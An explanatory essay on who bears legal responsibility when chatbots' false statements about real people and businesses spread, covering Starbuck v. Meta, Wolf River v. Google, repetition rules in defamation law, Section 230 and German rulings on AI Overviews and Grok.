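# Who bears responsibility when AI outputs cause harm only after users spread them

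## How an AI output reaches the public and whom it harms

Chatbots and AI search summaries sometimes produce false statements about real people and businesses. Many of these errors reach only one reader, but others reach the public because somebody posts, forwards or acts on them. By then, several parties have contributed: the developer, which trains the model; the deployer, which offers it to the public in a product (often the same company); the prompter, whose request produced the output; the sharers, who pass it on; and the platforms that carry their posts. Courts in the United States have started to decide which of them should be held responsible for the harm, mostly through defamation law, which deals with false statements that injure a reputation.

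The lawsuit *Starbuck v. Meta* arose from a screenshot posted on X. In the summer of 2024, Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, was campaigning against Harley-Davidson's diversity policies. On August 5, according to the AI Incident Database, a Harley dealer in Vermont responded by posting a screenshot of an answer from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The answer placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 and tied him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Starbuck denied this the same day, saying he had been at home in Tennessee during the riot.

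By the following April, the dealer's post had drawn only a little over 600 views, according to the complaint that opened the lawsuit, *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Starbuck, 2025). A second X user, with 731 followers, posted similar answers three days after the dealer and drew 1,723 views and five reposts. Starbuck nonetheless blamed Meta AI's outputs for death threats, lost advertising and refusals by several insurers. He offered little to separate harm from the screenshots, harm from other people's private chats with Meta AI, and hostility that his campaigns might have drawn anyway. He pleaded the claim about insurers only "on information and belief," a legal phrase for something the plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove.

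Starbuck tagged Meta's executives on X on the first day, and his lawyer wrote to the company. On August 9 Facebook's support desk replied that it did not understand how the company could be responsible, and suggested that he contact "the party responsible for posting the content." Two weeks later Meta's outside counsel reported "enhancements" to the chatbot and called the matter closed. In December Meta AI was still giving the riot story to a relative and a colleague of Starbuck's. Meta eventually blocked his name from the chatbot's written answers, but in April 2025 its voice feature repeated the story and added that he had pleaded guilty and denied the Holocaust.

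Starbuck sued Meta, and not the dealer, in Delaware on April 29, 2025, asking for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologized on X and conceded that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem," as reported by Parvini (2025), in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*. The two sides settled that August. Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on bias in its AI, and Meta declined to discuss money, according to Duffy, in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Meta never filed an answer to the complaint, so no court tested his allegations. (In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over similar outputs.)

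The AI output in *Wolf River Electric v. Google* reached the public without users sharing screenshots of it. According to the original complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), employees of Wolf River, a Minnesota solar contractor, found in September 2024 that Google was showing an AI-written summary at the top of searches for the company. The summary described Wolf River as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The summary cited four sources, but none reported such a lawsuit and two never mentioned Wolf River. Only readers who clicked "Show more" saw a note that generative AI "is experimental."

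Customers canceled contracts after reading the summary. One canceled a $39,680 contract in March 2025 after he had, in his word, "Googled" the company. Another canceled a $150,000 contract two days later, although Wolf River's chief executive had assured the customer that the claims were false. A non-profit organization then dropped projects worth about $174,000, citing lawsuits by the attorney general, though the complaint does not record where it had read about them. The three losses total roughly $364,000. Sharing played some part elsewhere, since Wolf River also complained of a Reddit post that repeated the claim and of competitors who used it in sales talks. But at least two of the customers seem to have canceled because of what they read on Google's page, without anyone sharing it with them.

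The company's full claim is far larger, with $24.7 million in losses for 2024 and total damages of $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The cancellations listed in the complaint all date from March 2025, so the company will need separate evidence for its 2024 losses. Google denied the defamation allegations in court and said that it had acted quickly to fix the problem, Futurism's *Pants on Fire* reported. In November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still brought up the nonexistent lawsuit, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprinted New York Times article. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, without ruling on who was at fault, because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

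### The path from model to audience

An output can pass through eight steps on its way to a mass audience. Many stop at the fifth, with a single reader.

| Step | Who makes the choice | What that actor can know at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | How often the model errs in tests, but not which false sentence will appear about whom |
| Deployment | Deployer | Who will use the product, where answers will appear and what warnings readers will see |
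| Prompt | Prompter | The purpose of the question, and whether it invites a damaging answer |
| Output | No person, though the deployer's filters may step in | The exact text, if the deployer records and checks it |
| First reader | Usually the prompter | The text, any warning beside it and whatever a quick check would turn up |
| First share | Sharer | That a chatbot wrote the text, and who is likely to see the post |
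| Platform ranking | Platform | How fast a post is spreading, but seldom whether it is true |
| Mass audience | Each later reader | Little beyond what the post itself shows |

The falsehood enters at the fourth step, where no person chooses the words. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns learned in training. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains that when reliable information is missing, the model fills the gap. The invented sentence reads as smoothly as a true one because the same procedure produced both. Some errors combine true facts about different people or companies. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a suit from 2023, the AI summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine used the word "however" to join facts about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with facts about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The Wolf River summary also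 looks like a blend, since Minnesota's attorney general had sued other solar companies and solar lenders, but not Wolf River.

Different actors along the path hold different parts of the information needed to prevent the harm. Meta could measure how often its model made errors about people, but it could not have predicted that a motorcycle dealer would receive this particular answer. The dealer could see the answer, knew that a chatbot had written it, and could have looked for a news report before posting. People who saw the post had less information than the dealer, since a screenshot usually omits the earlier conversation and any warning outside the frame.

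Deployers can also influence steps that appear to be the user's own. According to Wolf River Electric, Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name. If so, Google helped write the prompt that brought up the false answer. Google says its suggestions reflect real searches, so people who hear of the lawsuit and search for it could cause Google to suggest the same search to others.

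The two cases show almost nothing about platform ranking. Starbuck's view counts give the size of the audience on X, but he offered no evidence on whether X's software promoted the posts or readers came across them on their own. An Irish case shows more about how a platform delivers AI output to the public. Dave Fanning, a well-known broadcaster, discovered that a news site in India had used a chatbot to write an article about a sexual misconduct trial and had put his photograph on it. Nobody had charged Fanning with any such offence. The Star reported that Microsoft's MSN portal then carried the article, and that for a short time anyone in Ireland who opened MSN or used Microsoft's Edge browser could see it. One publisher and one platform put the story before much of the country without individual users having to share it. Fanning sued both the publisher and Microsoft.

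### What defamation requires

A defamation plaintiff in the United States must prove a false and damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff, publication (communication to at least one other person), fault by the defendant, and harm. Falsity is usually easy to prove in AI cases because a court can check, for example, whether a lawsuit or an arrest happened.

One answer to one user can count as publication, Quinn Emanuel notes, if the law treats the AI company as the speaker, which courts have yet to settle. Starbuck sued over six such answers, which Meta AI had given to colleagues, a family member and the head of a Washington think tank. He did not sue over the dealer's screenshot, although it had started the dispute and people who repeat a defamatory statement can also be liable for it.

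The reader must also be able to take the statement as fact, and on this point AI companies cite their warnings that outputs may be wrong. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Parvini that such warnings help a company only up to a point, because a speaker can't call a man a murderer just by first announcing that everything he says is unreliable.

Fault comes in two main forms. Private individuals and ordinary businesses generally have to prove only negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same position. Public figures have to prove "actual malice," which means that the defendant knew the statement was false, or seriously doubted it and went ahead anyway. Spite is not required. Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff with tangible losses, both of which make its case much stronger than some earlier suits over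 AI output, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Starbuck, an activist with a public following, pleaded both negligence and actual malice.

Both tests assume a speaker with a mind. It makes little sense to ask whether a language model doubted its output, so plaintiffs have to look for fault among the people who built and ran the system. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), two lawyers at the firm White & Case suggest that courts may ask whether a company was reckless in how it designed, trained or deployed a model, or in failing to correct it after notice that a particular output was false. In May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected the broadest version of this argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued over a false embezzlement claim by ChatGPT. The judge did not accept that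 releasing a model capable of inventing facts is in itself fault, and Walters had brought no evidence of specific carelessness. The ruling comes from a single trial court, and the law firm Haynes Boone lists several questions as still open, including what happens when a plaintiff has told the company about the error.

That question probably explains why Starbuck chose six outputs that all date from after August 5, 2024, the day he first alerted Meta. Courts usually judge fault at the moment of publication, so a later warning does not make an innocent statement malicious. But if a chatbot's answer counts as a publication at all, every new answer is a new publication, and by December Meta's lawyers had known of the error for four months. Meta could have replied that knowing about an error is different from being able to remove it. Grimmelmann, who thinks that AI companies can be liable, also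 calls preventing such inventions "an honestly difficult problem." The strength of that reply depends on what else Meta could have done in those months. It could have blocked Starbuck's name, a crude measure that it eventually took.

The two cases differ most on harm. Courts sometimes presume harm, but on matters of public concern a plaintiff may first have to prove actual malice, so most people who sue over AI output will need evidence of real losses. Wolf River can identify contracts by number and price, while Starbuck had a few thousand views and a list of misfortunes that he could only partly trace to a cause.

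### Cause, blame and payment

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told the New York Times that AI models can undoubtedly publish damaging assertions and that the open question is "who is responsible for that?" "Responsible" here can mean having caused the harm, being to blame for it, or having to pay for it.

Causation depends on what would have happened otherwise. The dealer would have had no screenshot to post if Meta AI had not given its answer, and the screenshot would not have received its roughly 600 views if the dealer had not decided to post it, although Meta AI would still have given the same story to others. Meta AI's answer and the dealer's decision were both causes, as was the choice of any reader who acted on the claim.

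People are to blame for a harm only if they failed to meet some standard of conduct. The homeowner who canceled the $150,000 contract directly caused that loss, but is hard to blame for trusting a summary with citations at the top of a search page. The dealer is easier to criticize, for using an unchecked accusation to attack an opponent in a public quarrel. Criticizing the dealer doesn't make Meta less open to criticism, because Meta had its own chance to act once it knew.

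The party that pays for a harm may or may not be the one to blame. Meta settled without any finding that it had done wrong. Bloomberg Government reports that business customers ask AI companies to promise in advance to cover defamation claims. Insurance may cover part of the bill, so the money can come from a party that neither wrote nor shared anything. The same two lawyers argue that companies which profit from AI-generated speech should also answer for its accuracy. Profit is a reason to put the cost on a company, but it doesn't show that the company was careless. Facebook's support desk treated blame and payment as a single question when it referred Starbuck to whoever had posted the content. The dealer had chosen to post it, but that could not settle whether Meta had been careless with the answer or owed anything for it.

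## How defamation law treats people who repeat a statement

Under defamation law, people who repeat a false statement are generally liable, and in most American states the person who first made it can also be liable for the harm that the repetition causes. Victims therefore do not have to choose between the two, though Facebook's support desk seemed to assume they did in its reply to Starbuck.

The usual statement of both rules is in the *Restatement (2d) of Torts*, whose defamation sections date from 1977. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, writes restatements to summarize the law courts have developed case by case. Courts don't have to follow them, but many do.

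### The two rules and the reasons for them

Under § 578, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable "as if he had originally published it." Naming the source or expressing doubt about the story is no defense. If a newspaper prints "Smith says that Jones stole the money" and Jones sues, the newspaper can't win just by proving that it quoted Smith correctly. Whoever repeats an accusation has chosen to bring it to new people. Without this rule, a person could spread a lie without liability by attributing it to someone who had already told it.

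Jones would still have to prove that the newspaper itself was at fault, whatever Smith knew. Someone who repeats a false report from a reliable source may still have taken reasonable care, so the source can be evidence of why the repeater believed it. Section 581 adds an exception for people who only deliver or transmit other people's material, such as booksellers. They are liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the material is defamatory, because booksellers aren't expected to read every book they sell. This exception can hardly cover someone who reads a chatbot's answer and then posts a screenshot of it.

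Under Section 576, the first speaker is liable for "special harm" that results when someone else repeats the statement if the repeater had a legal privilege to repeat it, as a witness in court does, if the first speaker authorized or intended the repetition, or if the repetition "was reasonably to be expected." Special harm means the loss of something with economic value, such as a job or a contract. The rule includes privilege because a privileged repeater isn't liable, which leaves the victim with no one to sue except the first speaker.

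Most disputes are about whether the first speaker should have expected the repetition. The ALI's official comment gives talking to a newspaper reporter as an example of when they should. It also covers speakers who spread a statement so widely that listeners could assume they didn't mind who heard it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, the comment also allows courts to consider "the known tendency of human beings to repeat discreditable statements about their neighbors" and whether the speaker gave any sign that the story should go no further.

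The case for § 576 is that people who can foresee that an accusation will be repeated, and make it anyway, have chosen to risk the larger harm. The main objection is that the repeater also chose freely, and the first speaker could not control that choice. English judges have argued over this objection for almost two centuries.

### The English test

In *Ward v Weeks* (1830), Bryce heard an accusation against the plaintiff and repeated it to Bryer, who then stopped trusting the plaintiff. The plaintiff sued the original speaker and lost. Chief Justice Tindal reasoned that Bryce's repetition was "the voluntary act of a free agent," or in modern terms an intervening act. In *Speight v Gosnay* (1891), Lord Justice Lopes listed four exceptions. An original speaker was liable for a repetition if they had authorized it, if they had intended it, if the listener had a moral duty to repeat the statement,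 or if the repetition was the "natural consequence" of the original statement. Later judges usually wrote "natural and probable consequence."

A mass media case, *Slipper v British Broadcasting Corporation* (1990), tested that last exception in the England and Wales Court of Appeal. A former detective complained that a BBC film about his failed trip to Brazil to bring back an escaped train robber made him look like a buffoon. The BBC had shown the film to journalists in advance to get publicity, and he wanted the court to count the newspaper reviews as part of the damage. The BBC replied that it was not liable for what independent critics wrote. The judges let his claim about the reviews go ahead. Lord Justice Bingham thought it unrealistic to treat the harm as ending with the first audience, because defamatory statements tend to "percolate through underground channels and contaminate hidden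 springs."

The first audience was much smaller in *McManus & Ors v Beckham* (2002), decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal. The owners of an autograph shop in Kent alleged that Victoria Beckham had loudly told three customers that the shop sold fakes, including a signed photograph of her husband, the footballer David Beckham. National newspapers picked up the story, and the owners claimed that they lost £37,225 in turnover over the next four months. The trial judge struck out the part of their claim that relied on the press coverage. All three appeal judges voted to restore it, without deciding whether the owners' account was true.

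The appeal judges then considered what the owners would have to prove. Lord Justice Waller distrusted the word "foreseeable" and used a case about a cricket ball to explain why. Balls had been hit out of the ground about six times in 28 years, so another was foreseeable, but the chance that it would hit a passer-by was so small that a reasonable person could ignore it. Waller would have told a jury to ask whether a reasonable person in Beckham's position should have seen a "significant risk" that the press would repeat the remark and add to the damage. Lord Justice Laws would have required the owners to prove that she foresaw, or should have foreseen, that further publication "would probably take place."

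The two formulas can give different answers. A one-in-five chance of press coverage might well be a significant risk, but it doesn't make coverage probable. Lord Justice Clarke agreed with both colleagues and saw no disagreement between them, so the English test is less exact than it looks. Laws thought exactness was hard to reach because judges were really deciding whether it was just to hold the first speaker responsible. Courts had long written as if a close enough look at the facts would show whether an intervening act had broken the chain of causation.

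*McManus* also matters for people who share only part of a statement or paraphrase it. The trial judge had objected that most of the newspapers had not repeated the full accusation that the shop habitually sold fakes. Waller replied that this would matter only if the owners were suing over the articles as separate wrongs. They were suing over the original remark and claiming the coverage as part of the damage it caused, so it was enough that the coverage repeated some of the remark's sting.

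### California and New York

California's rule is close to the Restatement's. In *Schneider v. United Airlines* (1989), a state appeals court wrote that the originator of a defamatory statement can be liable for each repetition "if he could reasonably have foreseen" it. Courts in Iowa and the District of Columbia have said much the same, and The Volokh Conspiracy describes this as apparently the majority view among the states. Read literally, California's wording is easier for a plaintiff to satisfy than Laws's, because people can foresee many things that probably won't happen.

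New York has followed the opposite rule since *Schoepflin v. Coffey* in 1900. Its courts do not hold first speakers liable for repetition "without his authority or request, by others over whom he has no control." The leading modern case is *Ronald Geraci v. Thomas Probst*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 2010. Probst and Geraci had been partners in a business that sold fire trucks on Long Island, where Geraci was also a fire commissioner. In 2002, after they fell out, Probst wrote to the other commissioners, falsely claiming that Geraci had shared in a commission on a truck sold to his own district. More than three years later, *Newsday* reported a similar allegation beside a large photograph of Geraci.

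The trial judge let the jury see the *Newsday* article. The jury awarded Geraci $2.95 million, which the judge cut to $800,000. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages. It found no evidence that Probst had contacted *Newsday* or had any control over what it printed, and it worried that a jury might make him pay for the newspaper's libel as well as his own. The majority reasoned that each person who repeats a defamatory statement is responsible for the damage the repetition does.

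Chief Judge Lippman added that Geraci would have lost on this point even under § 576, because Probst had not talked to a reporter or spread the accusation widely. The case therefore shows little about how much the two rules differ in practice.

Judge Smith, the lone dissenter, thought a jury could find that Probst should have expected press coverage of a corruption charge against an official. He also argued that the reason for New York's rule no longer held. In 1900 a victim had a fair chance of winning damages from a newspaper that repeated a lie. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove actual malice, so Geraci "never had a realistic hope of recovering from Newsday." Unless Probst paid for the harm done by the article, nobody would. The majority did not directly answer this argument, which has more force online, where a federal statute often protects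 the person who repeats a statement.

### Posts that friends pass on

By default, Canadian courts hold people responsible only for their own publications, with exceptions much like those in *Speight*. In *Pritchard v. Van Nes* (2016), the Supreme Court of British Columbia applied these rules to Facebook. Katherine Van Nes had been quarreling with her neighbor Douglas Pritchard, a middle school music teacher, over a noisy garden waterfall and a wandering dog. In June 2014 she posted a photograph of a mirror hanging outside his house and wrote that he videotaped her children "24/7." Pritchard had no surveillance cameras, and the mirror was an ornament.

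Van Nes had 2,059 Facebook friends, and her settings let any Facebook user read the post. Over the next 21 hours, 36 of her friends added 48 comments, some of which implied that Pritchard was a paedophile. One friend, Rick Parks, wrote "why don't we let the world know" and emailed the photograph to Pritchard's principal. Van Nes deleted the posts after about 27 and a half hours, but copies stayed up on other people's pages. At least one child left Pritchard's music program.

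Justice Saunders held Van Nes liable for the sharing on Facebook and for the email. He reasoned that the whole point of Facebook is to distribute what people post, so anyone who posts there must expect some sharing. He treated her as having "implicitly authorized" her friends to pass the accusation on, and he also called the sharing a natural and probable result of her post. On the email, he found that she ought to have known the story would spread beyond Facebook. He added that she had every chance to see Parks's comment and did nothing to discourage him. Pritchard received C$50,000 in general damages and C$15,000 in punitive damages, according to *Defamation Damage Awards*, a list of Canadian cases. The award also covered the comments by Van Nes's friends.

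Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, wrote that *Pritchard v Van Nes* raised the question of whether someone who starts a fight is liable for the pile-on, and she expected the court's analysis could have significant repercussions (Laidlaw, 2016). If everyone who posts on Facebook implicitly authorizes sharing, the exception for authorized repetition covers nearly every post, and little remains of the general rule that people are liable only for their own words.

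*Pritchard* is weak authority for such a broad result. Van Nes never filed a defense and had no lawyer at the trial. Nobody gave expert evidence about Facebook, so the judge relied on what he took to be common knowledge. The facts were also unusually bad for her, since she made nine more comments while the accusations grew. A more cautious user with 40 friends and private settings might have had a better argument.

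### When a repetition counts as a new publication

Most states have a single publication rule, which gives the victim one claim for a whole edition of a book or a whole broadcast, rather than one for every copy or viewer. The time limit for suing, often one year, runs from the first release. *The Single Publication Rule and Online Copyright*, a 2010 Harvard Law Review note, explains that the rule protects publishers from endless suits over old material. A new edition aimed at a new audience restarts the time limit, and even the morning and evening editions of one newspaper count separately.

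In *Firth v. State* (2002), New York's highest court extended the rule to websites, holding that each visit to a page is not a new publication, and other American courts followed. British Columbia's courts have been less willing to adopt the rule. In 2005 the province's Court of Appeal revived a claim over a defamatory post that a foster parents' association had left up on its online forum. A lower judge had applied the American rule and dismissed the claim as too late.

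The single publication rule covers one publisher's release of one item. If someone else copies the item and reposts it, that is a new publication by a new publisher.

Smith sought damages from Probst for the *Newsday* article, but he accepted that the article did not restart the time limit for suing Probst. On that view, victims can claim damages for later repetition only if they sue over the original statement in time. When a falsehood takes several years to reach a large audience, the victim may lose the claim against the first speaker before most of the harm happens.

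The ALI is now replacing its 1977 text. Its members approved a first draft on defamation at their 2026 annual meeting, subject to amendments, and lawyers may already cite it as the institute's position, according to the page for the ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The draft has sections on what constitutes publication, distributors, and single and multiple publications. None of its 14 section titles mentions harm caused by other people's repetition, so § 576 will probably remain the institute's guidance on that point until a later chapter appears. The draft also merges libel, which is usually written, with slander, which is usually spoken. The drafters say in The ALI Adviser's *why unify libel and slander* that digital communication has made the distinction untenable.

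### Section 230 and the person who shares

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The law is best known for protecting platforms, but the word "user" extends that protection to individuals who repeat other people's statements online.

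The leading case on individuals is *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 2006. Ilena Rosenthal, who ran an online discussion group, received an article by email that accused a doctor of stalking a radio producer. She posted it unchanged in two public newsgroups. The doctor and a colleague sued her, alleging that she kept republishing defamatory messages after being warned that they were false. A lower appeals court would have treated her like a bookseller, who becomes liable once notified that material is defamatory. The state supreme court held that she was immune with or without notice, and that it made no difference whether a user actively chose the material or passively passed it on.

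Much of the court's reasoning came from *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal case from 1997. If notice made an online service liable, anyone could get a post they disliked removed by complaining, because deleting it would be cheaper and safer than investigating. The California judges admitted that this argument is weaker for individuals, who handle far fewer posts and are more likely to spread something out of malice. But individuals also have less money for lawyers, and the word "user" in the statute is unqualified. The judges found immunity for people who spread defamation on purpose "disturbing" and left any change to Congress. Victims could still sue the original source.

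A user who adds to the accusation can lose the protection. In *La Liberte v. Reid* (2020), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered posts by the television host Joy Reid. An activist had tweeted a photograph of Roslyn La Liberte facing a 14-year-old boy at a council meeting, with a caption claiming that "they" had yelled racist remarks at him. Reid retweeted it and later that day wrote her own Instagram post attributing the remarks to La Liberte. The boy said that their conversation had been civil.

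Reid argued that her Instagram post only repeated what others had already published. The court replied that she had written the post herself. Under her theory, it said, a victim could sue only the first defamer, however obscure, and "no one's reputation would be worth a thing." La Liberte had dropped her claim over the retweet, so the court did not decide whether Section 230 protects retweets or word-for-word copies.

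In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), New Hampshire's highest court held that people who retweet others' content are immune under Section 230. Goldman (2022), in *Section 230 Protects Retweeting*, contrasts this ruling with one in which a user lost that protection by adding new material in a quote-tweet. Pressing the share button is therefore much safer than retelling the story in one's own words, even if both reach the same people. For someone who posts a chatbot's answer, protection would depend on whether the answer counts as another provider's information, which is part of the unsettled dispute over Section 230 and AI companies.

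### An example without AI

Suppose A tells B over lunch that a local caterer gave a wedding party food poisoning. The story is false, and A could have found that out with one phone call. B doesn't check it either and posts it to 50,000 followers. A company reads the post and cancels a planned $100,000 contract with the caterer. Courts compensate for lost profit, not the full contract price, so assume for simplicity that the whole $100,000 would have been profit. Assume also that the company would have hired the caterer if it hadn't seen the post.

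B owes the caterer $100,000 both under § 578 and in New York. Writing "A told me this" at the top of the post would not change that. Section 230 almost certainly doesn't help B, because A told B the story in conversation, not over the internet, and B wrote the post, as Reid wrote hers.

How much A owes depends on the state. A may owe something for telling one person over lunch, even though that did little harm, because courts often presume damage when a false statement attacks someone's business. B's post caused the $100,000 loss. Under § 576, A is also liable for that sum if A knew that B ran a popular account about local food, or said that people ought to hear about this caterer. A is probably not liable for it if A asked B to keep the story quiet and B had never posted anything similar. The caterer cannot collect the same $100,000 twice, and separate rules govern how A and B would split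 it. In New York, A owes the $100,000 only if A authorized the post, requested it or took some part in it. Fully expecting the post is not enough, so the caterer bears the loss if B has no money.

The results change if A puts the story online first and B only passes it on, and they change again if A sends it to B in a private email. In *Batzel v. Smith*, a federal case discussed in *Barrett*, a website operator had posted someone's email, and his immunity depended on whether he should have realized that the sender meant it to be posted online.

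| How B got the story | What B owes | What A owes under the Restatement | What A owes in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A said it over lunch and B wrote a post | $100,000 | $100,000 if A authorized, intended or should have expected the post | Only the harm from telling B, unless A authorized or took part in the post |
| A posted it publicly and B shared it unchanged | Nothing, where courts protect sharing as in *Barrett* and *Banaian* | Very likely $100,000, since people commonly share public posts | Only the harm from A's own post, unless A authorized the sharing |
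| A emailed it privately and B pasted it into a post | $100,000 if B had no reason to think A meant it for the internet | $100,000 if A should still have expected B to post it | Only the harm from the email, unless A authorized or took part in the post |

When B shares A's public post in New York, the caterer may have nobody to sue for the $100,000. Section 230 would protect B, if New York's courts agree with those in California and New Hampshire, and *Schoepflin* would protect A. The judges in *Schoepflin* justified their rule by saying that people who repeat a libel "thereby make themselves liable to the person injured," but that is no longer true of a sharer who has immunity. A New York court could still hold A liable by treating a public post as permission to share it, as Saunders did in British Columbia, or by adopting Smith's view that first speakers should pay for repetition they could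 expect. *Geraci* concerned a letter and a newspaper article, so the court had no reason to consider what someone authorizes by posting in public.

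## Whether the AI company published the statement in the first place

An AI company can owe damages for the repetition of a chatbot's answer only if the victim could have sued over the answer itself. The Restatement's rule on expected repetition adds to the damages for an original defamatory statement, so it has no effect if the first answer was not defamatory or the company was not at fault. AI companies have therefore focused their defenses on the first answer. They have argued that a private reply to one user is not a publication, that the words are not theirs, that sensible readers don't take a chatbot's output as fact, and that a company which warns people about errors has not been careless.

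### A reply to one reader

The argument about private replies is the weakest of these. Eugene Volokh explains in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that courts have long allowed defamation claims over personal letters, telephone calls and notes in a former employee's file. Some related claims do require a wide audience. A "false light" plaintiff, for example, must show that the statement reached the public at large, or enough people that it was practically certain to become public knowledge. Volokh thinks a chatbot that gives similar answers to many separate users could meet even that test, since a website also reaches its readers one at a time.

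OpenAI argued in *Walters* that ChatGPT's output was not a publication, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In January 2024, the Georgia court refused, without giving reasons, to dismiss the case. It ruled for OpenAI the next year on other grounds.

A statement made only to the person it concerns is not a publication. This is a problem for people who discover falsehoods by asking a chatbot about themselves, and it became the first dispute in Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) concerns 22 answers that Google's AI products gave between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included claims that Starbuck had been accused of raping a minor, had shot a man in the leg and had taken part in the Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of these claims is true. It asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, partly because Starbuck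 had not said who received the answers.

Starbuck pointed to his children, his colleagues, and two people he did not name who approached him in 2025. One asked him about the assault allegations, and the other believed he had joined the riot. His largest claim was that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. That number came from a supposed admission by Google's AI in a chat. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe that its AI routinely misrepresented him but was accurate on this occasion.

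The figure is poor evidence. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and a model can invent an exact number. The figure also refers to false statements about Starbuck in general, not to the 22 answers in the lawsuit. Judge Adams accepted it anyway, because at this stage a Delaware court must take a plaintiff's factual allegations as true and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. The judge reasoned that Google's AI could possibly have tracked its users, counted them correctly and answered without any manipulation by Starbuck, but warned that Starbuck might find it hard to prove later who had received the answers. Google's records, if it kept them and has to hand them over, would be much better evidence of the real number.

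### Whose words they are

Two German courts have held that AI output can be the company's own statement. The more detailed ruling concerns facts much like Wolf River Electric's. In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, linked two related publishers in Munich to subscription scams. Google's autocomplete had suggested the German word for "scam" after the name of the publishers' online shop. One summary began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The summaries tied the publishers to companies they had no connection to, and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

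On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Google had argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. For ordinary search results, German law requires a search engine to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation. The judges found that the summaries went well beyond search results. The summaries answered the question in new words and under new headings, and one ended with advice on what customers should do. Above all, they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed these accusations to Google because it had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms.

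Germany's Federal Court of Justice had justified the lighter rule for search results on two grounds. Search engines cannot reasonably vet every page they find, and people could not make sense of the internet without them. The Munich judges thought neither ground applied to an AI summary, because Google can compare the summary with its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can search without it. They also reasoned that victims cannot sue the linked websites over an accusation those sites never made, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have no remedy.

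Google also claimed free speech protection, but the court gave that claim little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they did not express anyone's convictions. The court thus treats Google as the speaker when assigning responsibility but gives it less freedom to be harsh or unfair than a newspaper would have. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood in the case ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary.

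The order is an interim injunction, which does not award damages. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) appeared that month. Google told The Decoder that it designs the summaries to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That may be true of most summaries, but not of the ones in this case.

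The other German case concerned xAI's chatbot Grok, which posts publicly on X. On August 6, 2025, Grok replied to a user with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which Grok said got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. On September 23, 2025, a Hamburg court, LG Hamburg (2025), granted an interim injunction against xAI without a hearing. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account, and that it didn't matter that an AI had written it.

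Grok's answer could reach an audience without anyone taking a screenshot, and xAI was in much the same position as any other account holder on X. The ruling is only a few paragraphs long, and xAI had offered nothing to show that the statement was true. The ruling therefore gives weaker support than the Munich ruling for holding companies responsible for what their chatbots tell users in private.

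### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

In the United States, whether Section 230 applies also depends on whose statement it is. The statute covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider.

The argument for protecting AI companies is that a chatbot writes only when somebody prompts it, and that other people wrote the text on which the company trained the model. The company runs the same software for everybody and does not choose the offending sentence. On this view a chatbot is a "neutral tool," and courts have let companies keep their immunity when users misuse neutral tools. The policy behind *Zeran* also supports this argument, because an AI company that became liable on notice would have a reason to block any name that drew a complaint, justified or not.

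This argument works best when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word or repeats an accusation that the prompter typed in. It is much weaker when the chatbot invents a lawsuit, because no user or website supplied the false statement. The company that built and runs the model then seems at least partly responsible for creating the statement, which is enough under the statute. Section 230 also leaves victims free to sue the original source, as the California judges noted in *Barrett*, but if a model invents an accusation, there may be no original source except the company.

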